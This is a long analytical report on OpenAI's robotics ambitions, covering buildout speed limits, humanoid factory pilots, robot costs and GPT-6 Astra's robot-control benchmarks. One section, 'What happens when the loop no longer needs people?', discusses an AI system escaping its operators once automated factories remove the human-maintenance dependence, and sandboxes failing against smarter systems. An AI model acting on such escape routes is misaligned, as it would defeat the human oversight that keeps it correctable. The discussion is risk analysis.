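A general-purpose robot could reduce a turbine company's loss if its orders don't last, because the robot can move to other work when a production line closes, while most of the line's own machinery cannot. It would not make the company more confident that the orders will last. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* raises a more direct remedy, which would need contracts and cash but no robots. AI companies could afford to pay the makers of everything except chips far more, enough to cover the risk of expanding, because chips account for 60–70% of what a data center costs to build.

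Altman also doesn't mention permits in his reply. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *'Clearly, people hate data centers'*, whose title quotes Altman, that seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data center near them, and that states are looking harder at the buildings' power and water use and the costs to local people. Robots cannot shorten a planning dispute, and they might lengthen one if they took construction jobs, which are one of the few benefits a data center offers its neighbours.

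### How much time could robots save?

If delays that robots could remove make up a share s of the time it takes to build a data center, robots could make construction at most 1/(1 − s) times as fast, because the remaining work would still take as long as before. If s is 40%, the limit is 1/0.6, or about 1.67 times. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster.

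The limit assumes that robots do their share of the work instantly. If they did it k times faster than people, the speed-up would be 1/((1 − s) + s/k). With s at 40% and robots twice as fast as people, the speed-up is 1.25. The eight weeks saved by the drilling robots are about 8% of a two-year project, which would make it about 1.08 times as fast. That is a good gain from a single tool, but it would take many such tools to reach the limit of 1.67.

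The figure falls further because some of the work overlaps. Builders pour concrete while they wait for transformers, so robots that speed up the concrete work shorten the project only if that work was holding it up. If a turbine won't arrive until month 30, finishing the building in month 20 instead of month 25 doesn't complete the project any sooner.

The same formula applies to cost. Chips make up 60–70% of the total, so if robots did everything else for free, a fixed budget would buy 1.43 to 1.67 times as many data centers. To go beyond that, robots would have to make the chips cheaper too, which is presumably why Altman's loop includes chip factories.

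### How fast could the loop grow?

These gains are one-time: a builder who works 1.67 times as fast finishes more data centers every year, but annual output does not keep rising. Growth compounds only if the output adds to the capacity that produced it, so that robots and factories make more robots and factories. A stock that grows at a continuous rate g a year doubles every ln 2/g years, where ln 2 is about 0.69. Doubling takes 23 years at 3% a year, which is typical of a healthy rich economy, and 1.4 years at 50%.

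One limit on g is the time an industry's equipment needs to produce enough to replace itself and cover everything it uses from other industries. If that takes two years, the stock cannot grow faster than 50% a year. Government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, can be used to estimate the limit for an entire economy.

The estimated maximum growth rate, g, is 1.15 a year based on the US tables for 2017, which means the economy would double about every seven months. This estimate assumes that robots and computers replace all human labour, that factories run as hard as they would in an emergency, and that nobody spends money on equipment only workers need. Energy is the tightest constraint. If the economy ran on electricity from today's solar farms, the maximum would fall to 0.48, or a doubling every 17 months, because the solar industry would need about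 1.6 years to reproduce itself.

Better technology could loosen that constraint. Most of the material in today's solar panels is there to protect them outdoors for 25 years. In about ten days, a thin panel meant to last one year could generate as much energy as it took to make the panel, its storage and 1,000 km of power lines. Once the factories and delays are included, the energy supply could double in a little over two weeks. But the design depends on a kind of solar cell that nobody yet makes at the necessary scale, and it covers only energy. Chips and robots have longer supply chains and need more precise manufacturing, and either could be the slowest step.

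All these figures are upper limits because they assume robots can already do everything, whereas Meta's robots need supervision to change a cable. The solar estimate also depends heavily on delays. If material waited a few days each time it moved between plants, the waiting would take longer than the processing. Real supply chains lose far more time than that to customs, contracts and inspections, so seven months is a poor forecast of what OpenAI's robots might achieve. The calculation does show that the physics of energy and materials would not by itself limit a fully automated economy to today's pace of growth. If growth stayed slow, it would be because robots remained unreliable, some parts remained hard to make, or people chose to limit growth.

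### What happens when the loop no longer needs people?

Fast growth of this kind worries people who study AI safety, partly because of the risk of losing control of AI systems. An AI system that escaped its operators today would depend on people for its hardware. Links fail constantly in a large data center, and if technicians stopped reseating modules and replacing parts, the machines would gradually stop working. This dependence is an unplanned safeguard that a Level 4 data center supplied by automated factories would no longer have.

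Altman acknowledged part of the problem in the conversation with Collison, saying that sandboxes, the sealed environments in which companies test AI, work only "to a point" against systems far smarter than people. If software barriers may fail, physical barriers matter more, and the loop he describes would remove some of them.

The other worry is concentrated power. Owners of factories and power stations have always needed workers to run them, and those workers can refuse. Whoever owned an automated industrial base would need the cooperation of far fewer people. Differences in growth would also compound. If two rivals started at the same size and one grew at a continuous rate of 1.15 a year and the other at 0.48, the faster would be about 7.5 times as large after three years.

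Huxiu reports that Altman says he would rather have a trillion AIs slightly above human level than a single superintelligence, and that he argues for releasing the technology gradually. He also criticizes his own industry for dwelling on unemployment, runaway AI and surveillance states. Having many AIs might stop any one from dominating, but it would do less to prevent concentrated ownership, because one company could own all the data centers they run on and the robots that build the centers.

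A sceptic would answer that the loop is fully automatic only if every step is. Robots would have to mine, refine, manufacture, install and repair, including repairing one another. Hong and colleagues warn that data-center technicians could simply become robot technicians, in which case people would still be needed. As long as one essential step requires people, the supply of people who can do it limits growth, and they can stop the loop.

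This answer is convincing about the next few years but less so as a permanent reassurance, because companies have the most to gain from automating whichever step still holds them back. It also suggests watching for robots that could repair data centers, power plants and other robots without help. These would change human control a great deal even if they built nothing new, while robots that carry racks or drill floors leave it much as it was.

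## How well do humanoids work in factories so far?

Robots that build other robots would have to do ordinary factory work all day, but most humanoids in factories today only move one kind of object from one place to another. None of them is OpenAI's, and nearly all the figures about them come from companies that make or use them.

A factory is a relatively easy place to try a new robot. The same part arrives in the same rack every minute or two, so engineers can train the robot on a few movements and count its failures. The layout rarely changes. The employer can train everyone who works near the robot and keep everyone else out. The employer knows how long the job takes a person and what a mistake costs, so it can work out whether the robot is worth its price. Warehouses have most of these advantages too. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, believes "that the path to getting to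 the home is through industry", according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026).

Factory managers judge a machine by its cycle time (how long one repetition of its task takes), its success rate (the share of repetitions it gets right) and its downtime (the share of planned working time it stands still). For humanoids they also need the number of interventions (times a person has to step in). One good figure means little without the others, because a robot can avoid mistakes by working slowly, and a human helper can keep its downtime low.

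### Figure's pilot at BMW

Two Figure 02 robots spent 11 months in a pilot at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, according to Assembly Magazine (2025). They took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on a fixture, where a conventional robot arm welded them. They had to place three parts per cycle, each within 5 mm of the right position. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports totals of more than 1,250 hours of running time and 90,000 parts.

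Figure also published its targets, which were a cycle time of 84 seconds, correct placement in more than 99% of cycles and no interventions. It did not publish how close the robots came to them, and it mentions "every intervention logged" but gives no count. The totals allow a rough estimate of speed. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts make 30,000 cycles, and 1,250 hours of running time works out to an average of 150 seconds per cycle, or about 56% of the target pace. The robots may have moved faster than that, because the running time probably includes waiting for the line.

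The 1,250 hours equal 125 ten-hour shifts, or about six months of weekdays rather than eleven. The early part of the pilot was practice. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that until March 2025 a single robot had been picking up and placing parts outside production hours, although Adcock had claimed in February that a "fleet" was already at work.

The forearm failed most often. It has to move in three directions and fit motors and wiring into a small space that heats up. The company removed a circuit board and the moving cables from the wrist in its next model, Figure 03. BMW was satisfied enough to continue, and in June 2026 it announced a new job for Figure 03. The robot will take unsorted parts from large containers and put them on a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them, according to The Robot Report's *BMW Group deploys Figure 03 humanoid after tests with previous version*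 (2026).

In May 2026 Figure also livestreamed its humanoids sorting packages. They sorted more than 30,000 in the first 24 hours, and Figure said they worked autonomously at close to human speed. But this was at Figure's own headquarters, and the robots sometimes paused or made errors. Ayanna Howard, dean of engineering at Ohio State University, thought they were still far from being fully autonomous warehouse workers, according to a summary of Business Insider's report on goargulaainews.web.app (2026).

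### Digit in warehouses

Agility's two-legged Digit has a much longer record. Agility reports more than 65,000 operating hours at nine customer sites (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). The best-known site is a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, where the logistics company GXO rents Digits commercially, not as a pilot, to move totes (plastic bins that hold goods).

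Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* presents the total at that warehouse as a milestone, but the rate is less impressive. If the work took one year of 250 working days, all the robots together moved 400 totes a day, or one every 72 seconds of an eight-hour shift. The work began in June 2024 and may have taken longer than a year, which would make the rate even lower. Some of the gaps between totes may have occurred because there were no goods to move.

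New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)*, from a firm that sells market reports, estimates that about 75 Digits are in use worldwide, with a plausible range of 40 to 150. If 75 is right, 65,000 hours comes to about 870 hours per robot, less than half of what a full-time employee works in a year. The tracker found only one other site where Digits are publicly known to work long hours, a factory in Cheraw, South Carolina, owned by the parts maker Schaeffler. They have worked eight-hour shifts there since early 2025. Toyota's plant in Woodstock, Ontario, is due to have seven, according to Robotics 24/7's *Agility Robotics announces agreement to deploy Digit humanoid*.

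Every Digit before the new version 5 had to stay behind physical barriers, Claims Journal reports. The GXO robots therefore didn't share a workspace with people, although NVIDIA, which supplies Agility's simulation software, describes them as working "alongside human crews". The barriers also limit how many robots a customer can use. Diez said nobody could put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needed its own plexiglass walls. Amazon, an early investor in Agility, has completed several pilots. When GeekWire asked whether Amazon was still an active customer, Agility replied that it looked forward to working with Amazon again once the new version was out.

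Agility expected to deliver the first of these robots in December 2026. It has more than $300 million in orders for them, all from one unnamed customer that has agreed to take 1,000 over three years if Agility meets certain milestones. Agility's revenue in 2025 was $1.8 million.

### Optimus in Tesla's own plants

Tesla can test Optimus without persuading a customer, yet it has the least to show. In June 2024 the company said two of the robots were working autonomously in a factory, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, expected a thousand or more by 2025. Electrek (2026) reported that Musk admitted in January 2026 that none was doing useful work. When an analyst on Tesla's earnings call asked how many robots were performing production tasks and how they had affected output, Musk answered that Optimus was "still in the R&D phase" and had done "some basic tasks".

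By October 2026 Tesla had started early production on a line in Fremont, California, designed to make a million Optimus robots a year. Musk now expects to deliver them to other companies around the end of 2027, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026). Before then Tesla has to improve the robot's AI and hands, and make it durable enough not to wear out after a month. Musk singled out the hands because the fingers must be soft enough to handle delicate objects but survive constant wear, and unlike skin they do not heal.

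### Chinese production lines

AgiBot's trial at Longcheer Technology, an electronics manufacturer in Nanchang, is better documented than most. The G2 robots, which have two arms on a wheeled base, pick tablet computers off a conveyor belt, insert them into testing machines and sort the good ones from the bad. In June 2026, AgiBot livestreamed the robots on a working production line for six days. They inspected more than 17,000 tablets with a 99.99% success rate, according to *China’s AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes* (Zhang, 2026).

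One robot lost contact with its testing machine, two tablets stacked up, and a person had to step in. The robot reported the fault, moved to another station and was working again about two minutes later. Before the livestream, the robots had spent about six months on the site, first on a secondary line and then, from March, on the main one. AgiBot says engineers fixed about 60 problems over the whole period, including faulty sensor readings that made robots collide.

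The accounts of this trial disagree. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) describes eight robots that worked around the clock and distinguished good tablets from bad with complete success. Zhang's account is more believable because it gives working hours of 8 a.m. to 7 p.m. and describes the fault. AgiBot puts the success rate in continuous operation at "over 99%", while a press release that AAP carried in April puts it at over 99.9%. For 17,000 tablets, those rates would allow up to 170 and 17 failures respectively, compared with about two at 99.99%. The April release also claims more than 140 hours of cumulative continuous operation, but another AgiBot release, AAP's *AGIBOT Unveils Four New Products at WAIC 2026* (2026), gives more than 64 hours in July. Both releases put downtime below 4%, or up to 26 minutes in an 11-hour day.

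If eight robots worked for 66 hours, together they finished a tablet every 14 seconds, or one per robot every 112 seconds. The robots spent part of that time waiting for the testing machines. AgiBot says a single operation takes 19–20 seconds but does not compare this with a person's time. Li Long, who runs Longcheer's robotics business, said matching the pace of human workers while staying very reliable was "the key problem we still need to solve".

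UBTech, another large Chinese maker, says its Walker S2 is 30 to 50% as productive as a human worker, TechSpot reports. The company hopes to reach 80% by 2027. MERICS's *UBTech* notes that the company's partnerships with large technology firms have so far been limited to pilots and proof-of-concept tests.

Xiaomi has tried humanoids in its own car factory. In the first trial, two robots worked for three hours and completed about 90% of their tasks, according to TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test*. Four months later, their success rate at loading nuts had risen from 90.2% to 98%, one percentage point below the workers' rate, TechNode (2026) reported. The factory finishes a car every 76 seconds, so with one operation per car, a 98% success rate means a failure about once an hour, while the workers' 99% means one about every two hours. Xiaomi did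 not report the cycle time, the number of parts or how much the robots did without help, as Humanoid.guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task* points out.

The battery maker CATL makes the boldest claim. According to Assembly Magazine, the company says its humanoid Xiaomo plugs in battery connectors with over 99% success, works about as fast as a skilled worker, and does nearly three times a worker's daily load. If the speeds are equal, the extra output must come from working three shifts. Caixin's *CATL Tests Humanoid Robots on Battery Production Lines* (2025) describes the programme as a test and "a cautious push", and reports that a CATL affiliate developed the robots. CATL therefore has an interest in making them look good.

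| Robot and site | Status | Speed against a person | Interventions | Downtime | Who supplied the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02, BMW | Pilot, finished | About 56% of required pace, estimated from totals | Not given | Not given | Figure |
| Digit, GXO | Paid use | Not given | Not given | Not given | Agility Robotics |
| Optimus, Tesla | Research and development | Not given | Not given | Not given | Tesla |
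| G2, Longcheer | In production, with a public trial | Below human pace, says the customer | One reported in six days | Under 4% | AgiBot and Longcheer |
| Unnamed model, Xiaomi | Trial in its own factory | Not given | Not given | Not given | Xiaomi |
| Xiaomo, CATL | Test in its own factory | About equal | Not given | Not given | CATL |

Companies readily publish totals and success rates but seldom say how often people have to help the robots, even though that can determine whether the robots save any money.

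### What does an hour of robot work cost?

In an example in the filing for its planned stock-market listing, Agility prices a Digit v5 robot at about $200,000, plus $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. Agility assumes the robot lasts five years, so the total is $400,000, or $80,000 a year.

Suppose the robot runs 16 hours a day for 250 days a year, or 4,000 hours. It works at half a person's speed, the top of UBTech's range, and needs six minutes of human help per hour. Assume that workers cost their employer $40 an hour, including taxes and benefits. A "useful hour" is the amount of work a person does in an hour, and it costs

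(F/H + w × m/60) / s

where F is the yearly cost of the robot, H is its running hours per year, w is the hourly cost of a worker, m is the minutes of help per running hour, and s is the robot's speed relative to a person. The robot costs $20 per running hour and the help costs $4. At half speed it takes two running hours to do one useful hour of work, so the result is $48, compared with $40 for a person.

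The speed, running hours and help are assumptions rather than measurements of Digit. Changing one at a time shows how much each matters:

| Assumption | Worse case | Cost per useful hour | Better case | Cost per useful hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed relative to a person (50%) | 30% | $80 | 80% | $30 |
| Running hours a day (16) | 8 | $88 | 20 | $40 |
| Human help per hour (6 minutes) | 15 minutes | $60 | None | $40 |
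| Working life (5 years) | 2 years | $81 | 8 years | $40 |
| Purchase price ($200,000) | $300,000 | $58 | $109,000 | $39 |

The lowest price is about $109,000, the average UBTech earned per full-size humanoid in 2025. It sold 1,079 that year for $118 million, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026).

Speed affects the robot's cost most, because doubling it halves the whole cost of a given amount of work, including the cost of help. Halving the purchase price saves only about a fifth. With the other assumptions unchanged, the robot matches a person's cost at 60% of human speed. Running hours are the next most important factor. In a factory that works a single shift, the robot would have to be 10% faster than a person to break even. Agility's battery runs for 90 minutes and charges in nine, so charging need not prevent a 20-hour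 day, but the factory must have enough work to fill it.

The need for human help also limits how much labour a robot can save, whatever its price. A robot working at half a person's speed does 30 minutes' worth of that person's work in an hour. If someone has to spend 30 minutes of that hour helping it, the robot saves no labour.

Most customers may rent instead. At $8,500 a month plus a $25,000 deployment fee, a Digit costs an average of $107,000 a year over five years, or about $62 per useful hour. Diez says Digit can cost less than an equivalent employee in jobs that are hard to fill, but customers have yet to test this, according to eWeek's *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging*. At the rental price and 20 hours a day, his claim would be true if Digit worked at about 64% of human speed or faster.

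### Would a simpler robot be cheaper?

At Longcheer, a fixed arm with a suitable gripper could load the same tablets into the same machines. If it cost as much as a Digit over five years but worked at human speed and needed one minute of help an hour, an hour of useful work would cost about $21, less than half as much as in the humanoid example.

A factory can reuse a humanoid when a job ends, though. As a rough estimate from the same formula, if the fixed arm were worthless after its first job and the humanoid could move to another for free, the humanoid would be cheaper only for jobs shorter than about 17 months. A humanoid might therefore suit a tablet factory, where models change often, better than a car factory, where a model can stay in production for years. A faster humanoid, working at 80% of human speed, would be cheaper for jobs of up to about two years and eight months.

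Moving a humanoid to a new task still takes work. AgiBot says its system needs no custom tooling and that it integrated the robots into Longcheer's line within 36 hours, but this followed months on a secondary line. Li said engineers still have to train the robots for every new application. Xiaomi's robots succeed 90% of the time at two newer tasks, sorting side panels and folding parts bins. That is about where the nut-loading job began, so the robots seem to repeat much of the learning for each task. The current Walker robots also need a person to change their hands between tasks, according to VnExpress' *Humanoid robots only half as efficient as humans*. BMW found a second job for Figure's humanoids, but gave it to a new model after Figure had retired the old one.

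A robot does not need legs to change jobs either, since AgiBot's robots can move to another station on wheels. In Leipzig, BMW is testing AEON, a humanoid from the Swedish company Hexagon that has both legs and wheels. With a wheel at the end of each leg, it rolls across flat floors faster than it could walk, and it can step over obstacles.

### What happens to factory jobs?

The clearest report of humanoids replacing workers is about CATL. CleanTechnica's *Humanoid Robot Battery Production* (2025) quotes a report that the robots were "replacing human labor in several critical processes". It does not specify how many jobs were affected or whether the workers were dismissed or moved to other work.

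Western companies describe the effect differently. BMW says it wants to protect its employees and use them effectively. When it announced the Toyota agreement, Agility Robotics said the companies would explore how automating repetitive, tiring tasks could reduce strain and free people for "more value-added work". Its chief executive, Peggy Johnson, has said customers are trying to fill labour shortages. All these statements come from employers or robot sellers. None includes an account from a union or from the people who used to do the work, or compares staffing before and after, so they don't establish what happened to anyone's job.

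The robot in the cost example works 16 hours a day at half human speed, so it does eight hours of human work. It needs 1.6 hours of human help, so it saves 6.4 hours, or about four-fifths of a full-time job. At that rate, 75 Digits would replace about 60 full-time workers across all their sites, too few to show up in employment statistics. The effect at a particular factory could still be large, and it would grow quickly if UBTech reached its target for speed.

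When an employer cannot fill a vacancy, using a robot does not necessarily put anyone out of work, but it gives the employer less reason to raise the pay until someone applies. Robots also create some skilled work, such as the training and repairs at Longcheer, but a person who loaded tablets would need retraining to do it.

### What does this mean for OpenAI?

OpenAI could get a robot into a factory fairly soon after building one that works. Figure sent robots to BMW within six months of first running the Figure 02, and began what it calls full deployment within ten. If OpenAI's demonstration in 2027 went well, a pilot in 2028 would be plausible. Making the work profitable would probably take longer. OpenAI would also need another company's factory, whereas Tesla, Xiaomi and CATL could start in their own. Foxconn is an obvious candidate, but it is leading a $200 million investment in Agility.

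OpenAI's best chance of an advantage is adaptability. If its general-purpose models let a robot learn a new job without weeks of work by engineers, a humanoid would be much more useful in factories whose products often change. The models would help less with hardware problems such as overheating forearms and worn fingers, which Figure and Tesla have had. Even a good model may still need data. Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practise tasks because, unlike its cars, its robots are not yet out in the world collecting data. Most of OpenAI's known data come from robot arms fixed in place.

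By the time OpenAI has a product, a factory manager will probably be able to compare it with a Digit at $8,500 a month. OpenAI could help with that comparison by publishing the cycle time and every human intervention from a full shift on a customer's line. A video of a humanoid assembling a part in 2027 would not help much.

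## Can a general-purpose AI model run a robot reliably and safely?

GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, controls robot arms better than purpose-built models in several simulated tests, without any robot-specific training. But it fails too often, and pauses too long between movements, to run a robot alone for a working day. For now it is more useful for planning or programming, while faster software moves the joints.

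### Two ways to control a robot

A specialised robot model converts camera images directly into movements. The usual kind is a vision-language-action model, and Google built the first one, RT-2, in 2023. Williams (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that Google's researchers further trained a language model that could already interpret images on 130,000 robot demonstrations. RT-2 takes an image and an instruction and produces numbers giving the gripper's next position and rotation. The robot moves, the camera takes another picture and the cycle repeats. Such a model learns from examples how to approach a handle or tilt a cup, but it works less well with robots and situations unlike those in its training data.

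A general-purpose model needs other software, which researchers call a harness, to control a robot's motors. The harness sends camera images to the model, turns the model's output into movements and reports what happened.

Early harnesses gave the model little to decide. In SayCan, a Google system from 2022, a language model scored each skill on a fixed list by how useful it would be for the task. The system multiplied that score by a learned estimate of whether the robot could perform the skill from where it was, then chose the skill with the highest result. If the task were to clean up a spill, fetching a mop from another room might score 0.8 for usefulness but only 0.2 for feasibility, for a result of 0.16. Fetching a rag within reach might score 0.6 for usefulness and 0.9 for feasibility, for a result of 0.54, so the robot would fetch the rag.

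In newer systems, the model writes a program that can include its own checks and call ready-made functions, such as one that finds a pot in an image or one that closes the gripper. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the program remains after the attempt that produced it, so people can inspect, repair and reuse it. According to *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), Nvidia promotes this approach as "agentic robotics".

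Astra can also control an arm more directly than earlier language models could. It specifies the exact position each gripper should move to next, and ordinary motion-planning software calculates the joint movements needed to get it there.

Engineers can combine a general-purpose model with a specialised one. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, the Galbot Team (2026) paired Astra with π0.5, a specialised model from the company Physical Intelligence. The combination succeeded in 48% of attempts on part of RoboDojo, a difficult set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots. Over 50 attempts, it used 625 million tokens, the small units of text and images that a model processes, compared with 1.13 billion for Astra alone.

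### Delay, lost connections and onboard computers

Astra is slow. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that it averaged 7.8 minutes per task on LIBERO-Plus, a set of simulated household chores, and 28 minutes on RoboDojo. Specialised models took roughly a ninth as long on LIBERO-Plus and less than a tenth as long on RoboDojo, although the setups were not identical. On a real robot, some tasks took Astra about 20 minutes. By comparison, Figure's robots at BMW were supposed to place three parts every 84 seconds.

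An arm bolted to a table can pause safely, but a two-legged robot has to keep its balance even during a pause. When Astra directly controlled a walking four-legged robot at 50 commands a second, it kept going for only five seconds, according to 虎嗅网's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026).

At that rate, each command has to arrive within 20 milliseconds. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a signal needs 10 milliseconds just to travel to a data center 1,000 km away and back, however fast the model runs. Controllers on the robot therefore have to handle balance and grip, even if a remote model does all the planning.

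Astra itself is far too large to run on a robot. The biggest version of RT-2, with 55 billion parameters, needed four AI chips outside the robot and still produced only one to three commands a second. At two bytes per parameter, RT-2's weights alone would fill 110 GB of memory. A robot could carry a bigger computer, but that would drain the battery the robot needs to move.

A robot that depends on a remote model can also lose its internet connection. Williams expects robots to need a small local model for when this happens. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*, considers the delays and connection risks of remote models unacceptable in industry. If the connection failed while a humanoid was halfway through pulling out a server, the local model would have to make the robot put the server down safely, not just stop moving.

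Writing the program in advance avoids much of this. Astra could spend an hour on the code before a shift, and the robot could then run it on its own computer, at full speed and offline. That works as long as the program covers everything that happens, so it suits a factory better than a home.

A human worker would also be much cheaper than Astra. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) found that each attempt with Astra controlling a real two-armed robot cost about $5. At that price, AI use alone would cost $2,400 for an eight-hour shift of 480 tasks, one a minute. A worker at $40 an hour would cost $320 for the same shift.

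### The Astranomy results

Fortune's report on OpenAI's reorganisation cited an Nvidia study called Astranomy, which *Pretraining Knows What, Simulation Teaches How* (2026) credits to Yang, Khetan and Zhang. They tested Astra on RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tasks. *RoboLab* (2026), which introduced the set, divides the tasks into three difficulty levels and describes them as tests of recognising objects, understanding how objects relate to one another, and following a procedure.

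O'Shei reports that an agent running Astra completed 74.8% of the tasks, while the best specialised model on the same leaderboard completed 51.0%. Astra completed 66.3% when it controlled the robot directly, according to 虎嗅网's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026). It reached 74.8% with support from Codex, OpenAI's software for running a model as a coding agent. Codex keeps track of a long session and can let the model write and run code. Vague instructions made little difference to the results.

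*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports different results from another test on the same tasks, with Astra scoring 57.1% on the standard budget and 69.2% on ten times that budget. Anthropic also has a general-purpose model that can do this kind of work, Opus 5.5. Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, said in October that it was slightly stronger than Astra, 虎嗅网 reports.

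| What controlled the robot | Success on RoboLab-120 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Astra with Codex | 74.8% | O’Shei |
| Astra, ten times the standard budget | 69.2% | *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* |
| Astra, direct control | 66.3% | 虎嗅网 |
| Astra, standard budget | 57.1% | *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* |
| Best specialised model in Astranomy's comparison | 51.0% | O’Shei |
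| π0.5, a specialised model | 28.0% | *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* |

Much of the variation in Astra's scores probably comes from the harness. *JustRUA* (Wang, Dang et al., 2026) measured the effect of changing one part of a harness at a time on RoboDojo, which scores each task from 0 to 100 and often gives partial credit. Astra scored 29.7 with the official harness. Moving to Codex and keeping every earlier image of the attempt raised this to 34.7. Stopping each movement after at most 0.8 seconds, so that Astra received new images sooner, raised it to 38.0. The biggest gains came from giving Astra depth estimates and letting it calculate positions with code, and the final score was 50.3. With the final harness, each attempt cost at least $12.53.

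Any robot maker that can rent Astra can make such improvements, so a better OpenAI model would not necessarily give OpenAI's robots an advantage over Agility's.

The highest scores come from ASPIRE, an Nvidia system in which the model writes a control program, runs it, looks for the cause of any failure and repairs the code. With Astra, it succeeded on 99% of 80 tasks in one simulated benchmark and on all of a few selected tasks in two others, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达开源机器人Harness！接入GPT-6 Astra一夜刷爆所有基准* (2026). These scores are not comparable with the 74.8% on RoboLab, because the tasks differ and ASPIRE can practise and correct its mistakes. A factory could allow this practice before putting a robot to work, but in a home the first attempt often matters.

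### What simulation leaves out

RoboDojo's simulated attempts end after 500 steps of movement, however long Astra spends computing between steps. On a real conveyor belt, a part would move out of reach while a slow model computed. Simulated grippers also don't wear out or overheat unless someone programs them to, and no people walk through the scene.

*RoboLab* reports that its simulation scores correlate with scores from real-world benchmarks. That makes its tasks a reasonable way to compare models, but a model that scores 74.8% in simulation wouldn't necessarily succeed 74.8% of the time on a factory floor.

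Zhou and colleagues tested Astra on a real robot with two arms and a wheeled base. They gave it five tasks and ran each five times, first without an example and then with one demonstration of a similar task.

| Task | No example | One example |
|---|---|---|
| Put a block in a bowl | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Pick up a mango next to a peach | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Fit a block into a close-fitting cup | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
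| Pour the contents of a cup into a drawer | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Swap fruit and vegetables on a shelf | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Overall, the success rate rose from 40% without an example to 80% with one. These figures are quite uncertain because each condition had 25 trials. If the trials are treated as a simple random sample, the results are consistent with true rates of about 23–59% without an example and 61–91% with one. The mango was longer than the gripper could open, so the robot had to turn its hand and grasp the narrow side without hitting the peach. Astra often tried to grasp the mango the wrong way round.

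Toropov's results were better. Astra succeeded in 90% of attempts at a test that required choosing the right object, compared with 30% for conventional control software. When Astra was limited to ready-made movements described in text, it succeeded in only 25% of attempts at an easier test.

### Connectors and hands

Precision is one of Astra's main weaknesses, and data-center work depends on it. In one trial that 虎嗅网 describes, Astra put a block in a bowl 19 times out of 20 but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot only twice in 20 attempts. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) ranked Astra first overall on RoboDojo in September, but Astra's success rate on the precision tasks was 4%. Wang and colleagues' harness raised its precision score from 12.7 to 29.1, which is still low for a robot that has to push a fragile connector into a server.

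Zhou and colleagues found that touch sensors helped Astra on five simulated tasks involving contact. It succeeded 14% of the time with cameras alone, 30% when it also received images from touch sensors, and 50% when the harness wrote out the measured forces as text instead. In one attempt at plugging in an HDMI connector, rising force showed that something was blocking the plug, and Astra corrected its position before continuing. A data-center robot that relied only on vision would lack this information when its gripper hid the socket.

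Most of these tests used simple two-fingered grippers. Zhou and colleagues also tried Astra on a simulated humanoid with jointed hands, where it succeeded in 19% of attempts, compared with 60.5% for the best specialised model. They suspect this is partly because each finger adds joints to coordinate and new points of contact. OpenAI could avoid the problem by giving its humanoid grippers, but Altman wants the robot's human shape to let it use human tools, and grippers would limit that ability.

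The Galbot Team got a more encouraging result with simulated humanoids that also had to walk. Astra beat the baseline methods on 13 of 30 tasks, while separate controllers, trained beforehand, moved the whole body. This division of work resembles the layered design that OpenAI's job advertisements suggest.

### Is robotics still a special problem?

In Shi's interpretation, OpenAI now expects robotics to follow from general AI. That expectation fits Astra's strengths. Across Zhou and colleagues' simulated benchmarks, Astra succeeded in 73% of attempts at tasks that depended on understanding what to do, but only 36% where precision mattered and 33% where the robot had to complete a long sequence. Progress in general AI clearly helps a robot understand its task, but it is less clear how much it improves the robot's physical skill.

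According to O'Shei, Russ Tedrake of MIT pointed out that companies with robots on factory floors collect data about those sites that general datasets cannot reproduce. The real-robot results partly support both views. One example doubled Astra's success rate, so it may need far less data than a specialised model, but the example had to come from a similar task. Figure and Agility can already record such examples at their customers' sites, while OpenAI's known data come from its own laboratory.

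Researchers remain divided. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich told Williams that one large model could eventually provide both good reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton did not expect Astra to "just take over everything". 虎嗅网 reported in October that most people at IROS, a robotics conference, thought general and specialised models would each have a role. The first robots OpenAI sells seem most likely to combine the two, given the limits on delay and onboard computing.

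### From scores to reliability

A job usually has several steps, and every one has to succeed. If each step succeeds 74.8% of the time, independently of the others, a five-step job succeeds about 23% of the time (0.748⁵).

Repeating tasks reliably is even harder. A robot that does 480 tasks per shift must succeed at about 99.8% of them (479 out of 480) to average no more than one failure per shift.

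| Success per task | Five steps in a row all succeed | Average failures in 480 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 66.3% | 13% | 162 |
| 74.8% | 23% | 121 |
| 90% | 59% | 48 |
| 95% | 77% | 24 |
| 99% | 95% | 5 |
| 99.8% | 99% | 1 |

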